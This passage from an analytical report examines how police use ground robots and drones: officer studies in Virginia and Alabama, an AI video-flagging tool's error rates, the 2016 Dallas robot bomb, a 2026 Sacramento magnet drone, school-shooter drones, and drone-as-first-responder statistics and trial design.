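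One officer could not drive several robots at once, so a department that wanted a fleet would have to automate more. Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, discussed this with eight officers from five Virginia agencies who had searched for missing people. The officers did not operate robots during the study. The researchers showed them slides and asked questions such as how they would use three robots to search a residential area.

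The officers described searches that follow a protocol but change constantly. Patrol officers fill in a standard state form about the missing person, and detectives then typically have up to two hours to learn more. The commander marks out search zones from the person's last known location and revises them as teams report back. Some agencies search in widening rings, while others follow pavements and creeks or start with places the person knows.

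Commanders often don't have enough people for missing-person searches, and they can call on other units or agencies only when a case is officially classed as "critical missing". One lieutenant said that "even small reductions in workload matter". Zhou, Twardy and colleagues conclude that robots could repeatedly check pavements and the edges of water, leaving officers free to interview families and coordinate teams. They recommend light supervision instead of constant steering, since a robot that needs its own driver does little to relieve a staff shortage. They also want a record of each change of plan, including the evidence behind it and who approved it. This record is similar to the decision log that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require for responsibility.

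Light supervision does not necessarily conflict with what the Dutch officers wanted, because the tasks are different. A robot that repeatedly checks the same pavement makes few decisions about people, while one in a drug lab may come across a suspect or an explosive. The recommendations also come mainly from the researchers. The officers discussed only a hypothetical fleet, and to respect confidentiality, the researchers took notes instead of recording them.

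### Letting software watch the video

A fleet of robots would also produce more video than officers could watch. Police already spend hours searching footage, often at 8 or 16 times normal speed. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detective said he might need 15 seconds of video from three or four hours.

The researchers first worked with five officers to decide what the software should detect. Their list of 38 kinds of event ranges from shootings to jaywalking, loitering and wearing a face mask. The officers stressed that context matters. For example, a group of people may be acceptable in a public place but count as loitering on private property. The officers also wanted the software to explain why it had flagged something.

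The team then used a remotely driven robot to record 20 silent patrol videos on a university campus, where 22 students acted out the events. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model analyzed the videos in short clips. For each event it flagged, officers saw a still image, a description, and the explanation and confidence level the model generated.

Nine officers tried the tool on three tasks in sessions of 75 to 120 minutes. They had to find video of a reported fight on a bridge, separate real events from false alarms in one shift's footage, and use witness descriptions to find people or vehicles. All nine completed the tasks without help and felt that the tool greatly reduced their workload compared with watching all the footage.

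They felt this even though the software made many mistakes:

| Video | Share of events found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 53% | 51% |
| Night | 79% | 44% |

Zhou, Park and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer events. Without their additions, about 70% of the same model's flags were correct, but it found only 36% of events. Newer models might do better on both measures.

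Six of the nine officers said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance. Missed events are harder to deal with because nothing draws attention to them. The software often missed events that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture. One detective said he knew where to start looking even when the software missed something, but he was testing the tool and expected mistakes. An officer at the end of a night shift might assume that nothing had happened if the software flagged nothing.

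Seven of the nine officers said a person still had to decide complex or ambiguous identifications, such as when two people looked alike. The officers also wanted to check every low-confidence flag themselves and make the final decision on anything that might go to court. One sergeant wanted someone to review the software's flags before they reached frontline officers. Taylor's experiment on radio dispatches supports such a review, since officers who heard a false report of a gun were much more likely to shoot a man holding a phone.

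Another detective said he could rely more on high-confidence flags and "just validate" them. This could be a mistake, because the confidence label is only the model's estimate, and the accuracy figures do not show whether high-confidence flags were right more often. The study also did not measure how many false alarms officers accepted or how many missed events they found. Some of the reduction in work could therefore come from automation bias, with officers checking less than they should.

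One officer wanted users to enter a case number before searching for anyone with the tool, and others proposed access limits and regular audits. These controls would help an outsider find out who searched for a person, but not whether the match was right.

The two Virginia studies appear to have drawn largely on the same officers, which partly explains why their findings agree. Judging by agency, rank and years of service, six of the eight officers in the search study match participants in the video study, and four of the nine who tested the video tool had probably helped to set its requirements. The officers were also interested enough in the technology to volunteer.

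### Restoring conversation at a distance

The Stockholm officers missed having two-way audio in 2007, and a later American project made conversation the robot's main purpose. The University of Alabama's *Mitigating Risks in Future Police Work through Social Telerobotic Communication* explains that technology that keeps officers out of danger can also leave them feeling physically and mentally isolated, which harms communication. The team built a small wheeled robot with a screen, cameras, a microphone, a speaker and an arm. An officer drives it with a game controller and can see and talk to the person in front of it.

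Bordbar, Salehzadeh and colleagues, in *Analyzing Human-Robot Trust in Police Work Using a Teleoperated Communicative Robot*, had 54 officers from four Alabama agencies try a teleoperated robot. The officers took a course on communication, including body language and cultural differences, and then learned to drive the robot and talk through it. The researchers could use only 37 officers' answers, because some of the others had not given the number that linked their questionnaires.

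After the course, the officers rated their trust in the robot at an average of 5.43 out of 7, significantly above the neutral score of 4. Their scores for negative attitudes to the social influence of robots fell from 4.11 to 3.78, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Without a comparison group, the robot's effect cannot be separated from that of the course. The trust questions asked about matters such as whether the robot and its controls were dependable, which is different from whether an officer can tell through the robot that someone is frightened.

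The officers cared more about practical features than about whether the robot looked human. Battery life was very important to 67% of them, and 65% rated voice and volume as important or very important. Only 5% thought a human appearance was very important, and 43% thought it was unimportant.

The same research group found less favourable attitudes when it asked officers about the future use of communication robots in police work. For *Exploring Law Enforcement Officers’ Expectations and Attitudes About Communication Robots*, Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024) collected written answers from 37 officers and held focus groups with 14. The officers were generally sceptical and had little trust in the robots, although most thought they could improve communication. The two studies' results are compatible, because an officer may trust a machine she has just driven successfully but doubt that it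 belongs in police work.

SRI, a research institute in California, designed a robot for traffic stops. It travels from the police car to the driver's window so the officer and the driver can talk by video while both stay in their cars. According to the Daily Herald, it can also scan a driving licence, take a signature and print a ticket. Its inventor, Reuben Brewer, admits its senses are less sharp than an officer's, but thinks they can come "pretty close". He also says it cannot remove human bias.

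SRI's *The GoBetween Robot* adds that the robot makes it hard for the driver to get out of the car and prevents them from driving away. A department that approved it only as a communication device would overlook that it also restrains the driver.

Neither project's published results establish how much human context a video conversation restores. Researchers could measure this by having officers talk to the same actors in person and through the robot, then asking both groups what they had understood. They would need both accounts because an officer might think she had calmed someone down when he had stopped talking only because he couldn't hear her.

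The Alabama project's leaders, Jalili, Griffin and Cousin, listed feedback from citizens as a next step, and members of the team published a paper on public perception in 2022. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also examines what people expect of security robots. But people's general opinions of robots may not predict how they would react to one at their bedroom door. None of the officer trials used a robot to confront a real suspect. After the Stockholm trial, Lundberg and Christensen called the reactions of people who encounter the robot the most significant open issue. They thought the robot might frighten a suspect, make him more aggressive or have no effect, and doubted that training exercises could show which.

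## Incidents in which police used robots against people

The best evidence on how frightened or violent people react to robots comes from real operations, but only a few have left much of a public record. The useful questions about each are what the police knew and through which sensors they knew it, how long they had to decide, who authorised the robot's use, what else they could have done, and what they recorded.

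### Dallas, July 2016

Just before 9 p.m. on 7 July 2016, an Army veteran named Micah Johnson began shooting at police officers as a protest march in central Dallas was ending. He killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians. Officers followed his blood trail into El Centro College and cornered him on the second floor. According to Police1's *Timeline*, the standoff began at about 9:15 p.m. and ended at about 1:28 a.m., when police detonated an explosive charge that a robot had carried to Johnson.

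For most of those four hours, the police tracked the gunman by sound. The negotiator, Larry Gordon, stood about 30 feet away behind drywall and kept moving so that the gunman could not aim at his voice, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026). Jeremy Borchardt, the SWAT officer who later drove the robot, could see only a sliver of the hallway when he arrived, as Thompson (2020) recounts in *Standoff*. Rifle bullets were going through the walls. Borchardt placed another robot in the hallway, and its camera let the team move further back and still have a second or two of warning if the gunman came out. The team could not pinpoint the gunman's position and was not certain that students and teachers had left the building. Two students were hiding there until morning, the German broadcaster DW reported.

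The gunman refused to give his name, falsely claimed to have planted bombs, and asked how many officers he had killed. The police chief, David Brown, thought he seemed delusional, while Gordon found him "very lucid, very sane, very determined". When Gordon offered him a chance to speak to television crews, the gunman said the talking was over. Brown and Gordon both feared that he would charge the officers.

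After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, Brown asked the SWAT team for a plan that would put no more officers in the line of fire, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). That would have been shortly before midnight. The team produced a plan in 15 to 20 minutes.

Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, seemed interested in the idea but balked at the size of the charge Borchardt proposed. A blast in a confined building could injure his own officers, but if they withdrew to a safe distance, the gunman might escape and kill more people. Borchardt replied that their orders let them use any available weapon once deadly force was justified. Hertel then agreed, and Brown, the chief, approved the plan. Brown asked about the size of the charge and told the team not to bring the building down, and he later said this was "the extent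 of my guidance". In Kwik's framework, Brown chose the means, but the officers who devised the plan had most of the awareness that the choice depended on.

The Dallas television station WFAA (2021) reconstructed the final minutes from interviews and police video. Someone, presumably the police, had told the gunman that the robot carried a phone. Through the robot's camera, Borchardt saw the gunman crouch with his rifle up and then almost lie down in front of the robot. Borchardt thinks the gunman expected officers to rush in behind it. Borchardt twice gave the command to detonate, but nothing happened. As he tried a third time, a colleague used a backup control and the charge exploded.

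The camera was good enough to show Borchardt one man with a rifle, but a last-second surrender would have been harder to act on. If the gunman had dropped the rifle and raised his hands, Borchardt would have had to stop both himself and his colleague, who may not have been watching the same picture. Having two people in control is a safeguard if both must agree. In Dallas either could set off the explosive alone, which made the explosion more certain and harder to stop.

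Telling the gunman about a phone may also make it harder for police to deliver phones by robot in later standoffs. Sending a suspect a phone this way, as the Stockholm SWAT officers hoped to do, only works if he believes the robot is bringing one.

### Why the Dallas police did not use tear gas

Borchardt's team considered tear gas. Many officers had arrived without gas masks, and they thought the gunman might have brought one. Borchardt also expected that gas would make him come out shooting. Brown later dismissed critics who suggested gas, according to Police Magazine.

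The missing masks are a weak reason not to use gas, because the standoff lasted four hours and more could presumably have been fetched. The fear that he would come out shooting is a much stronger reason. Gas works by driving a person out, so delivering it by robot, as Asaro suggested, would not have removed the danger to officers with little cover. They might have waited for him behind the concrete walls of the stairwell, where Borchardt had already urged them to go. Hertel worried that moving back would let the gunman escape, but the explosive plan also raised that problem. The published accounts explain why the team thought gas was riskier for its officers than the explosive, but they do not establish that gas would have failed.

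The team also rejected firing heavy rifles through the wall, coming through the ceiling, and sending a robot with a gun, which the gunman might have disabled first. WFAA reports that officers ruled out waiting because he could have charged them in the narrow hallway. This danger was real, so the Dallas officers were not entirely safe when they killed him from a distance. The bomb threat is a less clear argument for their decision, because it was a good reason to keep officers away from him but also a reason to hesitate before setting off a charge beside him.

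Brown treated the robot as a last resort. He told reporters that using it "wasn't a ethical dilemma" and that he would do it again to save his officers' lives, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. According to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, the prosecutor, Faith Johnson, noted that a grand jury has to examine every police shooting, so the review itself did not mean she suspected a crime. Her statement announced the result and the return of all the evidence to the Dallas police, but gave no reasons. It does not show whether the jurors discussed gas, waiting, or the students who might have been inside.

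The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiation. WFAA requested the records of the whole investigation in October 2018 and won a ruling from the state attorney general, but had to complain again before police released thousands of photographs and dozens of hours of video in 2021. In one released recording, officers discuss a backup robot in case the first "goes down again", according to the Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023).

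The robot's video would be the best evidence of what Borchardt could see when he gave the command. The journalist Jacob Silverman requested it three days after the killing (*Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, 2016). The department sent him scanned incident reports, and he replied that these had nothing to do with his request.

### Sacramento County, June 2026

On 18 June 2026, Sacramento County deputies surrounded a house where a man wanted for violating parole was hiding. Someone had seen him with a firearm earlier that day, and he did not answer negotiators, according to KFBK News Radio's *Deputies Use Drone With A Magnet To Disarm Suspect Hiding In Garage* (2026). A drone found him motionless in a corner of the garage with one hand under his body and a knife in the other. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports that deputies thought he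 was either playing dead or lying in wait. They flew in a drone with a magnet and used it to pull the knife out of his hand.

The pilot, Deputy Tom Lee, said the drones had shown that the man was alive and breathing. But a pilot who sees a man's chest rise and fall on video cannot tell whether he is asleep, pretending to be, or slowly dying of an overdose. A deputy or medic beside the man could have shaken him, felt his pulse and looked at his pupils. Lee thought it was too dangerous to send a deputy in, which seems reasonable because one of the man's hands was out of sight.

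The man did not attack when the buzzing drone came within inches of his hand and took his knife with a magnet. This helped the deputies conclude that he was in an altered state of consciousness and not preparing an ambush, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026).

Whether this was a rescue depends partly on what the deputies did next. Sergeant Edward Igoe told reporters that the man eventually came round after heavy drug use and that deputies kept trying to talk him out. A robot dog moved debris out of the way, and a police dog seized the man, who needed treatment for a bite. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* reports that the incident ended without the use of force, but this can be true only if a dog bite does not count as force.

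The operation combined several acts that a department should authorise separately. Flying a camera through the house was a search, and sending in the dog was a use of force. Taking the knife is harder to classify because the pilot could not be sure whether the man was conscious. If he was unconscious, he felt nothing, and removing the knife made it safer for medics to reach him. If he was awake, the drone's pull on the blade in his hand could have cut him or provoked him to attack. A pilot who cannot rule out that a person is awake should need the same approval to take a weapon from their hand as to use force.

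The reported sequence looks more like an arrest than a "rescue". "Rescue" would be fair if the deputies had removed the knife so that medics could go in at once. The deputies may have delayed because they still feared the firearm. But none of these news accounts says how long it took to reach the man after he was found motionless, which is the most important number for a possible overdose.

A SWAT officer suggested attaching the magnet to the drone, but it is unclear who approved it. The trade site DroneXL (2026) noted that the sheriff's office did not say whether the pilot had improvised or followed a written policy. The office released a video of the flight set to the theme from *Mission: Impossible*, according to *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* (Bindman, 2026).

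### Irritants and broken robots

In a 2014 motel standoff in Albuquerque, a police robot released an irritant and an armed man surrendered. This is a rare documented case of an American ground robot applying less-lethal force. The man's surrender does not establish that the operator could see him well. If the irritant had made him collapse behind the bed, an operator relying on a poor camera might not have been able to tell whether he was incapacitated or hiding. The police would then have had to choose between sending someone into the gas and leaving him in it.

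People also attack robots that police send in place of officers. The Portland man damaged a drone and a robot in August 2026 before any officer entered his home. In another Sacramento County standoff, which began with an argument between neighbours, a man shot down a drone before deputies detained him (CBS News, *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*).

Not every broken robot has saved an officer from attack, because some people who would smash a machine that has flown into their bedroom would not attack a person. An attack on a robot is therefore weaker evidence that someone is dangerous than the same attack on an officer. In Portland, the robot only delayed the violence, because the man went on to hit a police dog. Police also lose their view of the room when someone breaks the robot, and a bullet that misses a drone can hit someone behind it.

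Robots sometimes let police avoid using force. Police1 describes a case in Colorado in which a drone searched a crawl space, so police did not have to send in an officer or use chemical agents.

### Drones meant to attack a school shooter

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, has designed drones to confront a school shooter before police arrive. Company staff in Austin fly them remotely. The system does work close to that of police, but police do not command it.

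Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a proposed system in which a member of school staff raises the alarm with an app, drones leave boxes mounted around the building, and a team takes over. One pilot finds the school's own police officer and talks to police who are on their way. Others follow the attacker, choose the best views from the school's cameras, and speak to teachers and witnesses. The team also includes a tactical commander, usually someone with hostage rescue experience. The aim is to respond in five seconds, reach the attacker in 15 and incapacitate him in 60.

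The drones use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. If these fail, a drone can fly into the attacker at 60 to 70 miles an hour, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026). The company calls its methods non-lethal, but a blow to the head at that speed could cause serious injury.

When a suspect is barricaded, a robot's main benefit is that it lets police wait. Campus Guardian Angel chooses not to wait, because children may be dying. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, says most mass shootings end within two minutes. The team may have a better overall view than a single officer in a corridor, but it has only seconds to decide whether the person on the screen is the attacker or someone else, such as an off-duty officer with a gun. Having one pilot locate the school's own officer reduces the risk of misidentification but does not remove it.

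According to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026), the company will ask police for permission before using force but will not wait for an answer. The request is therefore only a notification, and the decision to use force is in effect made by a private employee in another state. There is a decent argument for not waiting, since a dispatcher who takes 40 seconds to find the right sergeant has used up a third of Marston's two minutes. But the school and the police would then need to agree beforehand exactly when the company may strike someone and who is responsible if it strikes the wrong person.

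Demonstrations provide little evidence about whether the drones would work. Hartman (2026) reports in *Photos* that the company had given 25 demonstrations by early 2026. At Deltona High School in Florida, three drones circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it. EFF objects that a real attacker would move and might shoot at the drones, endangering pupils fleeing behind them. The school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump sees "a high risk of unintended consequences". Chris Curran, an education professor at the University of Florida, sees a benefit in sending a drone into the room before a person. McClurg's simulation gives the idea some support in principle, but mainly for robots that release smoke.

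The pilot programs have run late. Florida provided $557,000 for three schools, and Hartman reported in March 2026 that their systems should be live by the end of that month. In May, Marston promised an August launch in Deltona, where the company planned to install 39 drones (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The Current GA (2026) reported that Georgia set aside $550,000 for five schools, but by late May one had declined and the other four were still deciding. By mid-October, according to Roebuck, Deltona's system was in use, the systems at five or more other schools were not operational, and nobody had used the drones in a real shooting.

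The school drone pilots will probably end without a drone being used against a shooter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a count of 435 American school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so eight schools with average risk could expect one shooting between them about every 780 years, or every 78 years at ten times that risk. The pilots can therefore measure false alarms, slow launches and collisions, which should occur much sooner, but they will not show whether the drones save lives.

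### Cases that nobody counts

People know about the Dallas incident because it was terrible and new, and about the Sacramento magnet because the sheriff's office publicised it. Police are unlikely to publicise an incident in which a robot frightened a man in a mental health crisis or lost its communications link halfway up the stairs.

Official definitions also exclude some incidents. Dallas County's *Critical Incidents Protocol* (2026), which specifies the incidents police agencies should report to the prosecutor, defines a "less lethal incident" as one that causes serious injury or death. If a robot sprayed a man with irritant and he recovered within an hour, the incident would not meet that definition.

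Selective publicity can make police robots look much more successful than they are. Suppose police in one state send robots towards armed people 300 times in a year, and the robot helps in 60 cases, makes things worse in 15 and makes no difference in 225. If the public hears about half of the successes, a fifth of the failures and none of the other cases, it sees 30 successes and 3 failures. That is a ratio of ten to one, when the true ratio is four to one. The public also cannot work out how often robots help or make things worse, because it does not know how many times police sent them.

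Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the robot. The Dallas gunman might have surrendered, killed himself, or killed another officer. The man in Sacramento might have woken up and dropped the knife, or died while deputies waited outside. Researchers could better estimate a robot's effect by comparing similar standoffs when a department's robot was available and when it was out for repair. Whether the robot is out for repair has little to do with how dangerous the suspect is, so differences in outcomes would be better evidence than any single incident.

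## Records of drone response programmes

Researchers need thousands of similar incidents to find out whether police robots help, and only drone as first responder (DFR) programmes produce that many. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that Chula Vista's programme alone has flown more than 25,000 missions.

The Chula Vista programme grew out of a unit of human scouts. After a police shooting in a neighbouring department in 2016, the city began sending plainclothes officers to emergencies ahead of uniformed patrols to observe and report back. Hickman and Jenkins (2024), in *Chula Vista Police Department’s Unmanned Aircraft System Program*, explain that the department later gave this job to drones. A drone arrives faster and puts no officer at risk, but a plainclothes officer at the scene could also hear what people were shouting.

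### One call, step by step

CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 guide for police, describes the usual workflow when a caller reports, for example, a man waving a gun in the street. Individual departments specify who or what decides at each step.

1. A person usually chooses the call. Many drone teams use Live911, software that lets them hear the caller while the dispatcher is still taking details. In Dallas, pilots send a drone to nearly every road collision in range and choose other calls by experience and intuition, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program*. In Chula Vista, the responding officer can also ask for a drone.
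2. A person usually launches the drone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, someone in the communications centre requests it and a pilot on a roof sends it up. But Miami Beach is testing drones that launch by themselves when an officer's body camera signals for backup. A product called Aerodome can decide whether an emergency call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one.
3. Software does much of the flying. Milwaukee's drones can fly themselves once someone enters the coordinates, Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Police Send Out the Drones* (2026) reports. In Lompoc, California, a civilian pilot clicks on a location and the system keeps the drone out of the airport's no-fly zone, according to KSBY's *Lompoc police use drones to respond to calls for service*.
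4. Department practice determines where the camera points on the way, and the operator takes over on arrival. Denver's pilots keep it angled at the horizon until the drone gets there (CBS News' *Pilot program using drones helps Denver police respond to emergency calls*). Officers watching the video in Chula Vista can ask for a different angle.
5. The operator decides what to tell the officers. Miami Beach splits the work, so that a civilian flies and studies the scene while a sworn officer handles the radio.
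6. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the drone pilot also decides whether anyone needs to go in person. Milwaukee is considering sending a drone first to low-priority calls that have waited for hours, to see whether there is still anything to attend to.

The drone then flies back to its dock, and staff log the flight.

Flying is the most automated part of a drone response, but the decisions about which calls get a drone and whether to cancel the patrol matter more to the people on the ground. If software selects the calls, it also determines which streets have a police camera overhead. Police may see the scene only from the air if the pilot cancels the patrol.

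### Better than the caller's account

Viewing a scene from a distance can add context, because a drone shows it to an officer before she arrives. Without the drone, she would know little except what the caller told the dispatcher.

In Fairfax County, Virginia, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow beside a road. A drone arrived in 57 seconds and showed a man pointing a stick at passing cars, so the police downgraded their response, according to WTOP News' *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026). In Chula Vista, a drone showed that a reported gun at a fast-food restaurant was a cigarette lighter. A pilot in Dallas told officers that a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a phone. Many officers in Taylor's experiment shot a man with a phone after hearing that he appeared to have a gun, so corrections like these could save lives.

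The police chose which of these stories to tell, so the stories do not show how often pilots are wrong. A department could measure that by logging every object a pilot names over the radio and what officers then find. CJTTEC suggests that departments track response times, calls cleared and use of force with and without a drone, but its examples do not include the accuracy of the pilot's reports.

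### What the drone still misses

Another Chula Vista case shows how much can depend on speech. A caller reported a woman firing a gun from a car park by the water. The drone found her, the gun and her car, which let police block both exits, but it did not reveal that the gun was an airsoft toy. Officers learned this when the passengers got out with their hands up and shouted it.

Chula Vista's drones have a loudspeaker but no way to hear an answer. CJTTEC notes that manufacturers are developing two-way audio, though a drone would have to land or hover low for it to work. Most programmes do not collect sound at all. This is partly a choice, since drones can carry microphones, according to a background report for the research organisation CNA (Christoff and Patterson, 2025). Montgomery County bans audio recording by its drones, which protects bystanders' conversations but prevents the pilot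 from hearing someone say they are surrendering. Its pilots can phone the original caller to learn some of what they miss.

A drone above a house cannot show its interior. Hickman and Jenkins describe a CNA team's ride-along with officers checking on a person in a mental health crisis who owned several guns. A drone overhead could show the exits and whether windows were ajar, but not whether the person was inside. The person who requested the check had given officers a key, but before they went in, a pilot flew a smaller drone through two of the three floors.

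Intent is even harder to judge from video. In Chula Vista, 37% of early DFR flights went to people causing a disturbance and 16% to psychological evaluations, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020). In these calls, more than half of the total, a person's state of mind may matter more than what they are holding. The Fairfax chief said the man with the stick was in a mental health crisis. The video could show the stick, but a frightened man and a man playing a stupid joke might look much the same from above.

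### What the departments count

Departments tend to publish how often the drone arrives first, how many calls it clears without a patrol and how many arrests it assists. To interpret each figure, readers need its denominator, which they sometimes have to work out.

Yucaipa Police Department's *Drone Pilot Program Launched in Yucaipa Enhances Public Safety and Operational Efficiency* (2026) covers 114 calls in two weeks. Drones arrived first at 81 of them (71.1%). According to the notice, no patrol was needed in 14.9% of "those incidents", which must mean all 114 calls rather than the 81, because 17 of 114 is 14.9% and no whole number out of 81 gives that percentage.

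In Oceanside, California, a lieutenant said drones reach the most urgent calls in two and a half minutes, "about a 50% reduction" (KPBS's *Oceanside looks to expand Drone as First Responder program, despite privacy concerns* (2026)). He was comparing that time with the department's five-minute target, not with patrols' actual response times. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) then reported that the pilot programme had halved response times.

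Some figures come from drone manufacturers or from events they sponsor. The manufacturer BRINC wrote *Policing Smarter From Above* (National League of Cities, 2026), which gives results for Schenectady, New York. At a conference session sponsored by Skydio, another manufacturer, a Cincinnati police official said that drones let the department call off a field officer 21% of the time (Police1, *The hidden return on DFR*). Both sources may be accurate, but an independent researcher should check their figures against dispatch records.

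The table also includes Fresno, California, based on Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*, and a two-week trial that the City of Bloomington, Minnesota, reported on its website. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Department | Calls or flights | Drone arrived first | No patrol needed | Arrests assisted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, from 2018 | nearly 9,000 | – | 2,160 (24%) | almost 1,000 (11%) | Hickman and Jenkins |
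| Brookhaven, 2024 | over 1,700 | 72% | – | – | CJTTEC |
| Schenectady | 1,529 | 868 (57%) | 497 (33%) | 84 (5%) | BRINC (vendor), in National League of Cities |
| Oceanside | over 1,300 | – | about 400 (30%) | – | KPBS |
| Bloomington | 396 | 47% | – | – | City of Bloomington |
| Fresno | 275 | – | about 20% | – | Fenley |
| Denver | 215 | over 80% | – | – | CBS News |
| Yucaipa | 114 | 71.1% | 14.9% | 12 (11%) | Yucaipa Police Department |
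| Fairfax County | 100 | 71% | – | – | WTOP News |

Bloomington's trial included police-dog tracks and high-risk traffic stops, where officers are usually on the scene before anyone considers sending a drone, so its 47% does not mean that its drones were slow. A department can raise its percentage by leaving such calls out.

Calls cleared without a patrol also cover different kinds of incident. In Cincinnati, they include collisions where the cars had already left. In Oceanside, a police lieutenant described people who had refused to leave a shopfront but walked away when they saw the drone. In those cases the drone did more than observe, because it made people leave. Nobody asked them whether they needed help, and they may have come back soon afterwards.

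These figures don't measure how often a pilot cancelled a patrol that somebody needed. A department could find out by sending an officer to a random tenth of the calls that a pilot wants to clear. It could also count repeat calls from the same address within a day. Brookhaven estimates that a drone response costs about a tenth as much as sending an officer and a car, so departments have a financial reason to cancel patrols and ought to check for such mistakes.

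The arrest figures are weaker evidence of benefit, because officers may have been about to make some of those arrests without the drone.

### The Montgomery County trial

In October 2025, CNA's *Integrating UAS to Enhance Public Safety Operations* described the benefits of using drones as first responders (DFR), including better awareness and outcomes, as "yet to be empirically demonstrated". In December 2025, Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who had been a police officer for 20 years, began collecting data with police in Montgomery County. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls his study the first randomised controlled trial of DFR.

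The first results cover 652 drone deployments over five months. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. Pilots decided that 19.5% of deployments, or about 127, needed no officer in person. These results are close to what departments report about themselves, which makes the departments' figures more believable.

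The programmes may start timing at different moments, so Fairfax's average of 83 seconds may not be as much faster than 4.6 minutes as it looks. Montgomery starts timing when someone calls, while Brookhaven's 70 seconds seem to start when the pilot launches the drone.

Almost half of Montgomery's drone flights arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. Much of the drones' lead therefore came from not waiting for a dispatcher, since pilots listen to emergency calls live and can launch at once. Patrol officers could avoid some of that wait too if they had the same software for hearing calls live, as Chula Vista's officers do. To isolate the drone's own effect, a trial should let officers in both groups listen to calls live.

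Response times also improved on calls that got no drone, presumably because drones had freed patrols to attend them. If so, comparing calls with and without drones understates the drones' effect.

### What a fair comparison needs

These first results do not measure use of force, and faster arrival does not necessarily mean less of it. Mourtgos and his colleagues addressed use of force in a second study, with a large urban department, and planned to publish it in summer 2026.

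Comparing how often police use force on calls that got a drone and calls that didn't would be badly misleading, because the two groups can contain different mixes of calls. Suppose a city has 1,000 calls about weapons, on which police use force 4% of the time, and 9,000 other calls, on which they use it 0.2% of the time. Drones go to 500 calls of each kind and have no effect on the use of force. Police will use force on 21 of the 1,000 drone calls, or 2.1%, and on 37 of the other 9,000, or 0.4%. The drones will seem to have made force five times as likely. In a city that sends its drones mostly to road collisions, where police rarely use force, the same comparison will make drones seem to reduce it.

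The remedy is to decide by chance which eligible calls get a drone. In *Trial Phoenix*, Coles (2026) registered a plan to do this in San Francisco. For each call on an approved list of low-priority types, the pilot flips a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The plan also compares these calls with similar ones in a second district, used as a control, which helps account for drones freeing patrols for other calls. A pilot who badly wants to see a scene could flip again, so a computer draw would be safer.

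San Francisco's trial will not settle how drones affect police use of force either. Police seldom use force on low-priority calls, and the plan measures officer safety only indirectly. It uses the types of call that tend to injure officers, and the types that drones have handled in their place, to estimate the danger officers avoided.

A trial would have to be large to detect a change in police use of force. If police use force on 1% of eligible calls and drones halve that, researchers need about 4,700 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Montgomery's rate of 652 deployments in five months, reaching 4,700 deployments would take three years. Several departments could finish sooner by pooling their calls.

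Departments already withhold drones for reasons less useful than a coin flip, though some people will object to letting chance decide on a dangerous call. Lompoc's pilots cover 40 hours a week, so whether an emergency gets a drone depends on when it happens. When two urgent calls come in and only one drone is ready, drawing lots would be about as fair as relying on a pilot's intuition, and it would help the department learn what difference a drone makes.

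### One pilot, several drones

Drone as first responder (DFR) programmes have grown mostly because police departments are short of officers, so departments have an interest in letting one pilot handle several drones. Fresno says its pilots can already do this with appropriate training.

The least demanding way for one pilot to fly more than one drone is a relay, in which a second drone takes over before the first runs out of battery. The pilot briefly has two aircraft in the air but only one scene to understand. Skydio, which sells drones and the software to run them, says that on average 17% of calls needed more than one flight (Skydio, 2025).

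Two drones at two scenes are much harder for one pilot to supervise. Suppose each scene needs the pilot's full attention 40% of the time, at unrelated moments. With two scenes, both will need her at once 16% of the time. With three, at least two will need her at once 35% of the time, and with four, 52%. When that happens, at least one drone is filming someone while nobody watches its video. If the drone is following him automatically, the pilot has gone from being in the loop to being on the loop, and she may not notice, for example, that he has put down a knife.

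Flying several drones to their destinations is less demanding than watching several scenes, since software does most of the flying. Limiting how many scenes a pilot may watch at once would therefore protect people better than limiting how many drones she may have in the air.

Departments also want to remove the person stationed on the roof where the drones launch. In Chula Vista, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regarded the contractor at the launch site as the pilot, even while an officer indoors controlled the drone, and the contractor could take over from the officer. Oceanside wants docks that charge the drones so that it no longer has to pay someone to stand on the roof, change batteries and watch for obstacles. This would save money, but it would also remove a second person who could notice that something was wrong.

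### What aviation law allows

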